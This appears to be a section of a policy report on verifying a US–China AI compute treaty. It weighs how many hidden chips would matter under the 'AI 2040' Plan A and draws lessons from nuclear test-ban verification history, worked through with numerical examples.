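The gain from cheating depends on what a given number of hidden chips could achieve. Compute has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, and one would be harder to set because the same chips do more useful work each year as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed estimate of how much compute a government could hide and how far it could get with it.

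### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 and describes its plan, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI would have surpassed humans in every way in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay this until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through the makers' customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. After a temporary shutdown, both would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would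 stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs of that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A lets the stock of chips grow quickly and tries to hold back algorithms, whereas Scher's treaty would restrict research itself. The reasoning is that algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't. If a government can't add to its hidden chips, they become a smaller share of the world's compute every year.

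### The share that stays hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan are competent. The limit is how much China could hide before the United States got unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might suspect much more than they could prove.

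The often-quoted 0.1% is therefore the optimistic end of this estimate. When the project released the scenario, its median estimate of the hidden stock was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, ignoring the chance of discovery. That would be 0.75% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. Astral Codex Ten uses a figure slightly above the interval, with 98.5% of chips traced and 1.5% hidden.

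The same percentage means very different numbers of chips in different years. *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project wrote for an earlier scenario, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, with the total growing by a factor of 2.25 each year.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 0.1% hidden | 1.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (sold by the end of 2025) | 20,000 | 280,000 |
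| 100 million (forecast for December 2027) | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| 200 million (scenario, start of 2029) | 200,000 | 2.8 million |

Smuggling gives a rough check on the interval. If China declared everything except the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, it would be hiding about 3% of the world's compute today, more than twice the top of the interval. The same chips would be 0.3% of the scenario's world stock of 200 million, well inside the interval. The interval therefore depends on the world's stock growing about as fast as the scenario assumes, and on smuggled compute growing more slowly.

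### Why a thousandfold slowdown is enough

The hidden share also limits how strict it is worth being with the chips that inspectors can see. Suppose an agreement lets monitored data centres serve customers but forbids them to train new models. The verifier may not be able to prevent training there entirely, but it can make it slower. If h is the hidden share of the world's compute, and training on monitored chips runs s times slower than normal, then

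remaining training capacity = h + (1 − h)/s

The table gives the result as a percentage of the capacity the world would have without an agreement.

| Slowdown on monitored chips | 0.1% hidden | 0.25% hidden | 1.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.20% | 0.35% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 0.26% | 1.4% |

If 0.1% of compute is hidden, a thousandfold slowdown makes the monitored chips about as useful for forbidden training as the hidden ones. Slowing them ten times further would reduce the compute available for forbidden training by less than 0.1% of the total. If 1.4% is hidden, the monitored and hidden chips are equally useful at a slowdown of only about 70 times. Once the two are equal, the verifier would do more good by spending money on finding secret clusters than on stricter monitoring.

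Even a hundredfold slowdown may be hard to achieve. One idea is to limit the data links between racks of chips, which training uses much more heavily than serving customers does. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than four days to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter. But developers have trained smaller models with updates compressed about 150-fold, which would cut the transfer to about 45 minutes. If the racks exchanged updates after every five minutes of computing, training would then run only about ten times slower than normal. Nobody has shown that such compression works for the largest models, but the link limits would probably still need to be combined with other measures, such as replay.

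Chip-hour accounting has a similar problem. In the hypothetical data centre with a 2% error, about 6.6% of the chips could do undeclared work before the verifier had a 95% chance of detecting it. That is nearly five times the top of Plan A's range for hidden compute. If every monitored site had the same error, a violator would do better to cheat on declared machines than to build a secret cluster.

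### Three ways to define a significant amount

Negotiators could define the significant amount as the compute needed for one forbidden training run, which is how regulators already think. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 386,000 chip-days on H100s, or 4,300 chips for 90 days. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so a 90-day run at the threshold would take from 430 to 430,000 chips, depending on the proposal.

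This definition leaves out the experiments that come before the final run. OpenAI's final runs took less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so a violator who had to discover everything alone might need ten times the compute of the run itself. But Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so the violator could skip most of the experiments. A single run is therefore a better measure when research is open than when developers keep their methods secret.

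A second possibility is to set the threshold for hidden compute at a fixed share of the permitted total, such as 0.5% of all declared research compute. This suits an agreement under which everyone continues at a controlled pace, because the danger is that one side gets ahead. It is also easier to verify, since the threshold grows with the size of the fleet, as measurement errors do. The IAEA once used a goal of this type at large plants, based on what its measurements could detect, and then dropped it. The drawback is that the amount needed to cause harm doesn't grow with the total. A model that could help design a pathogen needs the same number of chips however large the fleet is, just as a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however large the plant is.

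The third approach counts AI researchers. If developers come to rely on AI agents for research, a violator could do the same, so the significant amount would be enough chips to run a given number of agents. For scale, Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. The number of chips needed depends on the model's size and how fast it has to work. Running 30,000 agents would take 3,000 H100-equivalents at a tenth of one per agent, or 300,000 at ten per agent. If half of a secret project's compute went to the agents' experiments, the range would be 6,000 to 600,000.

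| Definition | Example | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | 4,300 |
| One training run | 10²⁷ operations in 90 days | 430,000 |
| Share of the permitted total | 0.5% of 10 million research chips | 50,000 |
| AI researchers | 30,000 agents and their experiments | 6,000–600,000 |

All of these are smaller than the research fleet of a leading developer. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have about an eighth of that, and the 500,000 in the scenario's branch would be nearly three fifths.

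Counting the AI agents doing research comes closest to serving the purpose of a limit on research, but nobody can yet say how many agents of what quality would be dangerous, and a developer's figures for its own agents are hard to check. A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to write into a treaty, but it would allow a large research programme made up of many small runs.

### The same chips under a cap and under a ban

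How much hidden compute matters also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. A commenter on the scenario suggested that China, the United States and its allies should instead destroy much of their stock of AI chips, along with the factories and the machines that print the most advanced ones. The commenter thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain if the deal failed. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. One problem, the member said, was that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A", but might if everyone else had stopped.

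The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would equal 0.1% of that research compute, and its owner would fall further behind every year unless it found something the others had missed. Under a complete halt, the same 100,000 chips would be all the research compute in the world. The reply described a possible 2040 in which negotiations were still dragging on and a secret project, with algorithms ten to a hundred times better than in 2030, was a few years from fully automating AI research. The writer didn't claim to know which plan was safer.

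The commenter answered that a secret project would have less to seize in a world without large data centres. Under Plan A, a government that secretly built a smarter AI could move it onto some of the huge legal clusters and use the robots and drones that the growing economy had produced. Without those clusters and machines, it would first have to build an industry, which other countries would see. This is a fair objection to a deal that lets compute grow quickly. But it applies only if 100,000 chips can produce a better AI than the legal ones, which is much less likely when the legal ones have a thousand times as much compute.

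A significant amount suited to Plan A would therefore be too high for a treaty that halts development, such as the one Scher works from. An agreement that caps research falls between the two, and its significant amount should depend on how low the cap is.

### Better algorithms shrink the amount

An atom bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did when the IAEA adopted its values in 1977, apart from improvements in weapon design. The compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen steadily. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a significant amount that starts at M chips is

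M / gᵗ

after t years. At threefold gains a year, it falls to a third after one year, a ninth after two and 1/243 after five.

Threefold a year is close to the usual central estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from language models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In the reply about the 100,000 GPUs, the assumed rate for a secret project working alone was much slower, ten- to a hundredfold over about a decade. The table starts from a significant amount of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

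| Efficiency gain per year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times (tenfold in a decade) | 63,000 | 32,000 |
| 1.6 times (a hundredfold in a decade) | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.8 times (Epoch AI, slow end) | 30,000 | 5,100 |
| 2.8 times (Epoch AI, central) | 12,500 | 550 |
| 5.3 times (Epoch AI, fast end) | 3,600 | 24 |

After five years, the possible values differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion. A 90% chance of finding at least one of 100,000 misused chips in a registered stock of 20 million requires about 460 random inspections. With threefold gains each year, the same chance would require about 4,100 inspections after two years and more than 110,000 after five. After about two and a half years, the hypothetical data centre's accounts, which can miss 6,600 accelerators, would be too imprecise to detect a significant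 amount that started at 100,000, even if the violator used only that site.

Algorithmic progress matters less if the parties define a significant amount of hidden compute as a share of the permitted total. Better algorithms help the legal developers as much as the violator, so the violator's relative position stays the same. But they would still reduce the number of hidden chips needed to create any fixed danger, such as a model that can design weapons.

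Plan A tries to slow the erosion by steering companies towards improvements that come from more compute. It also requires them to publish their research, so that they gain less by racing to find new methods. The AI Futures Project accepts that any secret project would get a new method immediately and that nobody could undo this. According to a podcast quote that a commenter posted in the AI Futures Project discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

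Some critics doubt that regulation could slow algorithmic progress much. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training technique, and everyone else copying the technique before the American regulator understood the problem. The commenter thought governments could slow progress by at most a factor of two this way, and preferred to control factories and machines, which are physical objects. At half speed, algorithmic gains would be about 1.7 times a year instead of three, and the significant amount would fall to a third of its starting value in two years instead of a ninth. That would help, but negotiators would still have to revise the amount every year or two.

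Another commenter argued that limits on giant clusters may not be enough, because researchers could discover and publish a learning method that produces dangerous AI on modest hardware. By a common estimate, the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the peak speed of one H100. If some future method matched the brain's efficiency, the significant amount might be a few chips, and no accounting of compute would detect an amount that small. A further commenter considered this unlikely, saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence for that figure. Developers report that many ideas fail at scale, which supports this view but doesn't rule out an exception.

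Astral Codex Ten gives this erosion as one reason not to wait too long for a deal. Once an academic lab's hardware could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and the United States and China could no longer make a deal that works without trust. That point is within a few decades, according to the post. At Epoch AI's central rate, it could come much sooner, because a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years.

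### Conversion time for compute

For compute, the equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time runs from the start of undeclared work to a result that someone can copy, such as a trained model or a new method. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on a small portable drive, and the description of a new method may fit on a few pages. Once the result exists, inspectors can seize the chips but can't be sure of recovering it. This makes late detection worse than in the nuclear case, where inspectors may still find the plutonium.

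A training run is the simplest case to calculate. The table assumes that all the hidden chips are H100s working on a single run at 30% utilisation.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| 500,000 | 19 hours | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| 1.5 million | 6 hours | 3 days | 26 days |

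These are minimum times, because a violator would have to test its software first, and chips in several secret places couldn't work together as efficiently as chips in one building. But better algorithms shorten a run on the same number of chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run that takes 39 days now would take about four days in two years.

To catch the violation before the run ends, the verifier needs

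checking interval + time to investigate ≤ conversion time

If an investigation takes two weeks, checks must be no more than 25 days apart to catch a project with 100,000 chips before it reaches 10²⁶ operations, so monthly checks would be slightly too slow. For a target of 10²⁷ operations, quarterly checks would be ample. A run of 10²⁵ operations would finish before the investigation did, so the verifier would need continuous monitoring and a way to stop the chips quickly. A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs more frequent checks as well as more sensitive ones.

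If the errors are mostly systematic, checking more often reduces accuracy less than it does at a reprocessing plant. A weekly balance of the hypothetical data centre would then detect the same 6,600 accelerators as a monthly one, but three weeks earlier. If the errors are mostly random, a weekly balance is about half as sensitive as a monthly one.

It is harder to estimate how long research by AI agents would take. If 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would put in about 131,000 researcher-years of working hours in a year, or 2,500 a week. If they were as good as human researchers and could divide up the work perfectly, they would finish a programme of 1,000 researcher-years in under three days. But many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Twenty four-day experiments run in sequence take 80 days, however many agents there are. If that is typical, a quarterly check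 would come too late and a monthly one would leave about seven weeks for an investigation.

The small experiments in such a chain would be almost impossible to find, because half of the innovations in Scher's example needed fewer than 8 chips. The verifier's best chance is to detect the large tests that check whether an idea still works at scale. Those tests are short training runs, so the table applies to them too.

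### More than a decade, or less

Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculations, a government with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI so fast that their owner gains a decisive advantage. This long conversion time is one reason the plan aims to finish its safety research within about ten years.

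In the scenario, the world is about a year away from superintelligence when the deal takes effect, but the Chinese secret project doesn't reach it until about 2044. When a reader questioned this gap, the AI Futures Project answered that the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for research.

The project's share of research compute is therefore 0.5%. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, the project would take 200 years to do what the whole world could do in one. Few people think speed rises that steeply, because researchers with more compute also duplicate each other's work and try less promising ideas. If speed instead grows with the square root of compute, the project would take about 14 years, close to the scenario's date, although the AI Futures Project's model has more parts than this calculation.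 The table applies both rules to other amounts of compute.

| Hidden chips | Share of research compute | Years if speed is proportional | Years with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 67 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 36 | 6 |

Under the square-root rule, the project's median hidden stock of 1.5 million would need about eight years, and the top of its interval about six, both less than the ten years Plan A needs. The estimate also leaves out published research that the secret project could use, which would shorten the time further. If the relationship is anything like a square root, Plan A can tolerate 500,000 hidden chips but not 1.5 million. By this reasoning, the significant amount for Plan A is around one million H100-equivalents.

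### Would anyone notice?

Long conversion times give other detection methods a chance to work, even if compute accounting fails. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the supply chain thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a secret project. If that figure covers ten years, it is equivalent to about an 11% chance each year. Over a 39-day training run, the chance would be little more than 1%, which makes espionage nearly useless against projects that short, though it is a serious safeguard against those that take a decade.

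The same commenter believed that most GPUs break after about five years, so a secret project without new supplies would shrink. But at the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, more than 95% would survive a decade, though ten years of heavy training may wear them out faster. Becoming slow compared with new chips is probably a bigger handicap than breakage, but only if others are still making new chips.

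The AI Futures Project expects that by the scenario's last years, lie detectors and better verification will make everyone very confident that no secret project exists. It is less sure about detection, but thinks somebody would very likely detect a secret project as large as the Chinese one in its branch. The lie detectors and verification technologies don't exist in a usable form today, so the early years of the deal would depend on spies, customer records and inspections.

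Critics also disagree about whether governments would cheat. Some commenters thought that a country frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal wouldn't want a secret project. Another replied that each side could always gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the deal allows, and that if both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower ceiling and still be tempted to exceed it. A reader of the launch post argued that China would benefit from signing and cheating however its secret project turned out, because the deal would slow down the Americans. Semafor columnist Reed wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. These doubts are about whether the deal could happen or last, but they also affect the significant amount, because the more a government expects the other side to cheat,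 the less hidden compute it will tolerate.

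## Who decides how much doubt is acceptable: the 1963 test-ban talks and a compute treaty

Even with an estimate of how much hidden compute would matter, a government must still decide how much risk of missing it to accept. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar question between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Scientists could estimate what the instruments would miss, but the governments had to decide whether that was good enough, and they never agreed on underground tests.

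### Three inspections or seven

Instruments could detect a nuclear test in the air or under water by its radio waves, sound or radioactive debris. A deep underground test produced only seismic waves, and seismographs couldn't always distinguish these from an earthquake's. The remedy was to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. By early 1963, the Soviet Union would accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted seven.

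Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace how the estimated number of ambiguous events changed. The experts from both sides who met in Geneva in 1958 had data from one underground test. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest.

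| Estimate | Ambiguous events a year | Where and how strong |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American) | Worldwide, 5 kilotons or more |
| US Air Force seismologist, 1959 | 700–3,000 | Worldwide, 5 kilotons |
| The same, Soviet Union and China only | 100–500 | 5 kilotons |
| Implied by the US proposal of 1960 | About 67 | Soviet Union, magnitude 4.75 or more |
| US research programme, 1962 | 10–15 | Soviet Union, magnitude 4.75 or more |
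| In hindsight, by the early 1970s | About zero | Soviet Union and China, 5 kilotons |

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither three nor seven inspections a year was derived from seismic measurement, and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. This is largely right, but the American figure had some basis in measurement. In 1960 Washington proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified events, which it thought would deter cheating, and that came to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The American demand fell with the estimated number of events, to 8–10 in late 1962 and seven in February 1963. Moscow had offered three in August 1960, according to Time, then withdrew the offer and later returned to two or three. It had always held that the number was a political matter. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January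 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a Soviet diplomat still complaining in January 1963 that Washington tied inspections to unidentified events.

Under its own 30% rule, the United States would have needed only three to five inspections for the 10–15 events it expected in 1962, close to what the Soviet Union offered. The comparison isn't exact, because by then the United States also wanted to ban tests below magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union had about four times as many shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 as above 4.75. The 30% figure was a judgement about deterrence and could not have been derived from seismology.

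To illustrate the dispute between the two sides, suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which events to inspect at random and always recognise a test. The table gives their chance of finding at least one secret test.

| Inspections a year | One test | Two tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 37% | 74% |
| 5 | 33% | 57% | 92% |
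| 7 | 47% | 73% | 98% |

Three inspections would probably have exposed a programme of five tests a year, but seven would have missed a single test more than half the time. The adequate number therefore depended on whether one secret test mattered.

Domestic politics limited both leaders. Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. At a White House meeting on 1 August 1962, he said he understood that his defence secretary could accept six inspections instead of 12 to 20 (Naftali 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). Senator Richard Russell had told officials that morning that better science might justify fewer inspections, but that he would "vigorously fight" any treaty that gave up international supervision of the monitoring posts.

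In 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that the talks had reached a "complete impasse". He couldn't tell whether Khrushchev was bargaining hard, didn't want a ban, or couldn't accept more than three inspections for internal reasons. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes were in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, where there was little for a spy to see. Wiesner therefore suggested accepting three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as a nationwide quota of five.

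The governments left the problem unsolved. The treaty they concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and provided for no inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Most of the doubt was temporary. Seismologists learned that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger waves along the surface. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that key advisers had underestimated what monitoring could do, partly because so few underground tests had taken place.

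### What seismic monitoring can do now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also banned underground tests, but it has not entered into force. Its monitoring network has 170 seismic stations. According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, the system can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the 5 kilotons that the Geneva experts discussed.

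In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, and an American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he also said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. The CTBTO said the events were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT and that it couldn't determine their cause from this data alone. China called the accusation groundless. An expert told NPR (2026) that nobody could confirm or deny a test, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.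 Better instruments have made it harder to dispute large explosions, but governments still dispute whether smaller ones took place.

### Adequate and effective verification

American officials and analysts later tried to say in general terms how good verification had to be. During the debate on the SALT II missile treaty, the usual word was "adequate". Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, academics at Ohio State University, defined it in a paper for a mock Senate hearing, printed in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They considered verification adequate if it made "the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation", even if it missed some minor breaches.

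The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, its senior arms control adviser, explained the term in a speech of 15 December 1987, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). If the other side exceeded a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, he said, the United States wanted "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". At Senate hearings he added that the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", according to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005).

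Both definitions exclude small violations and require timely discovery, but they differ in the purpose of that discovery. If the purpose is to deter, a 20% chance of detection may be adequate when the penalty is heavy enough. A 20% chance can't be effective in Nitze's sense, because four violations in five would succeed.

Nitze was defending the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile, and that only inspections "anytime, anywhere" offered any hope of a guarantee against this. The United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But he argued that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, so the missiles would have little military value.

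In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, and the United States learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had a total of 72. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. Hafemeister, who worked on the treaties as a Senate staff member, considers the case confusing because American negotiators had avoided asking about such arrangements to protect a similar one with West Germany. The 72 missiles were about 4% of the 1,846 that the Soviets destroyed under the treaty, and the administration still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

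In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a further requirement. Verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger.

The argument that a cheat must pass through several visible stages is weaker for AI. Milburn and Watman pointed out that a new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each of the last four stages, it would miss all four only about 6% of the time. But a developer that already has the chips can start a forbidden training run without building anything, so a monthly balance may be the only check before the model is finished.

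### Inspection and espionage

Governments also limit verification because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft freely photograph their territory, to reduce fears of a surprise attack. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* explains that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The flights would have supplied that information. The proposal could have reassured both sides, but it would have been dangerous for the weaker one, and the Soviet Union refused.

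According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The conflict is worst where allowed and forbidden work take place in the same buildings. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are large industrial sites that need a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military.

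A cap on research compute would make this conflict sharper than a limit on training runs would, because the verifier would also have to see what each job was for.

### Daley's loop

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, applies these ideas to an imagined treaty between the United States and China. Each side could carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips only if the run was declared in advance and monitored. The treaty is meant to give warning and wouldn't cap anything. Daley assumes that both governments want warning more than secrecy. He accepts that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to agree.

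Monitoring data would reveal more than whether a country is complying. Even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and an adversary could store the data for better AI systems to analyse later. A government that fears this will restrict what it hands over. The other side is then less certain about compliance, and its domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

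In the hypothetical data centre with 100,000 accelerators, a monthly error of 2% gives the verifier a 95% chance of detecting about 6,600 undeclared accelerators. If the developer then withholds detailed power records and the error doubles to 4%, the detectable amount rises to about 13,200. If critics respond by demanding a 99% chance of detecting the original 6,600, the error must fall to about 1.7%, which would require better data than the verifier had before the developer withheld the records.

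Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification for the last step in the loop, from doubt to higher demands. Instruments have measurable limits, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some of them exaggerate it. In the test-ban debate, opponents of a treaty emphasized decoupling. One physicist calculated in 1959 that a cavity could weaken the signal as much as 300-fold, while a government panel put the figure at about ten. The practical difficulties got less attention. In 1962 the US government planned a cavity for a small test explosion at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, although it didn't have to keep the work secret.

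Governments can also use verification demands to avoid an agreement. According to SIPRI, President Nixon told his negotiators to raise the issue of on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, though he must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept inspections.

Daley's loop is plausible, but the test-ban talks are mixed evidence for it. Better seismology led Washington to ask for fewer inspections, and Moscow didn't reduce its offer in response. Much of the improvement came from seismographs outside the Soviet Union, which revealed little except explosions and earthquakes. Instruments inside a rival's data centres would reveal much more, so the loop is more likely to appear there.

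Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. The jointly vetted computers in Baker and colleagues' scheme have the same purpose. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

Timing matters as much as access. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning". This applies Nitze's standard to software, where it is harder to meet because a large secret project could finish a run within weeks. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that escalate, for example from extra inspections to loss of market access.

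### Whether to publish the thresholds

Daley wants the parties to define a significant breach, and its consequences, before the treaty starts. Otherwise, opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the treaty is unverifiable. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, is more sceptical about settling everything beforehand, and says nobody can decide in the abstract how good is "good enough". The treaties he describes are very precise about what they limit (START I had 124 definitions), but whether a violation had occurred, and what to do about it, remained political decisions.

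A published limit doesn't prevent disputes if the parties disagree about how to measure compliance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, because the estimates depended on how to correct for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan charged the Soviets with a "likely" violation. After measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, his successor withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, believes the process was politicised. A compute treaty would likewise need both a limit and an agreed way to convert chip-hours into operations.

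Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the main objection to fixed limits at the 1962 meeting. The Soviets could always test smaller devices, he said, and "enlarge their level of safety". A developer cheating on a compute treaty could do the same by staying well below the alarm threshold. If it ran 1,000 undeclared accelerators in the hypothetical data centre, the verifier would raise an alarm in about 13% of months, compared with 5% for an honest developer.

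However, keeping the threshold secret would do little to catch this cheating developer, which could estimate the verifier's measurement error. Because 1,000 accelerators are only half of one sigma, a threshold low enough to detect them half the time would also trigger an alarm for an honest developer in 31% of months. If the monthly errors are independent, adding up a year's balances, in the spirit of James Baker's requirement, would raise the chance of detection to about 53% with a 5% false-alarm rate for the year. If the errors are systematic, the chance stays at 13%.

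Keeping the threshold secret also has drawbacks. Honest developers need to know it to decide how accurate their records must be. A verifier that never announced it could choose it after seeing the results, and in an international body, officials from the inspected countries would probably learn it anyway. The case is therefore stronger for publishing the significant amount, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, as the IAEA did with its original goals.

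It makes more sense to keep secret which sites and records the verifier will check, and when. The test-ban quotas would have worked this way, since both sides would have known the number of inspections but not which events the inspectors would choose. But once inspectors had used their third visit, a cheat could have tested safely for the rest of the year. Wiesner's preferred version would have reduced this problem by pooling 15 inspections over five years, with at most four in any one year, so that inspectors could hold some in reserve.

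Publishing a number also makes it harder to change, and a compute threshold would need frequent revision as algorithms improve. Daley suggests that governments, laboratories and chip makers start joint tests of what monitoring systems can detect and what information they leak, before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises without a treaty.

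## A research compute budget worked through with numbers

Before negotiators can publish or hide their thresholds, they need a set of numbers that fit together. An invented regime shows how each choice limits the others. Its assumptions are:

- Fifty developers each run one declared data centre with 100,000 identical accelerators.
- Each developer may use 10% of its accelerators, or 10,000, for research. It declares 70,000 for customer service, and the other 20,000 are idle on average.
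- Once a month, the verifier balances each site's chip-hours. Sigma is 2% of the available compute, equal to 2,000 accelerators running all month.
- The errors follow a normal curve and are independent between sites and between months, unless stated otherwise.
- A developer that cheats does so at a steady rate.

The 2% error comes from the earlier example of a single data centre and is probably optimistic. Verifiers couldn't get the error that low with power readings alone, judging by the limits Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

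### Four numbers for one site

Negotiators might first ask the verifier to detect 5,000 accelerators of excess research, half the permitted budget, within a month, with a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. With a 2% sigma, the verifier can't meet all four requirements. The smallest excess it can detect that reliably is 6,600 accelerators (3.29 sigma), as in the earlier example. That is two thirds of the research budget, so a developer allowed 10,000 could be running 16,600.

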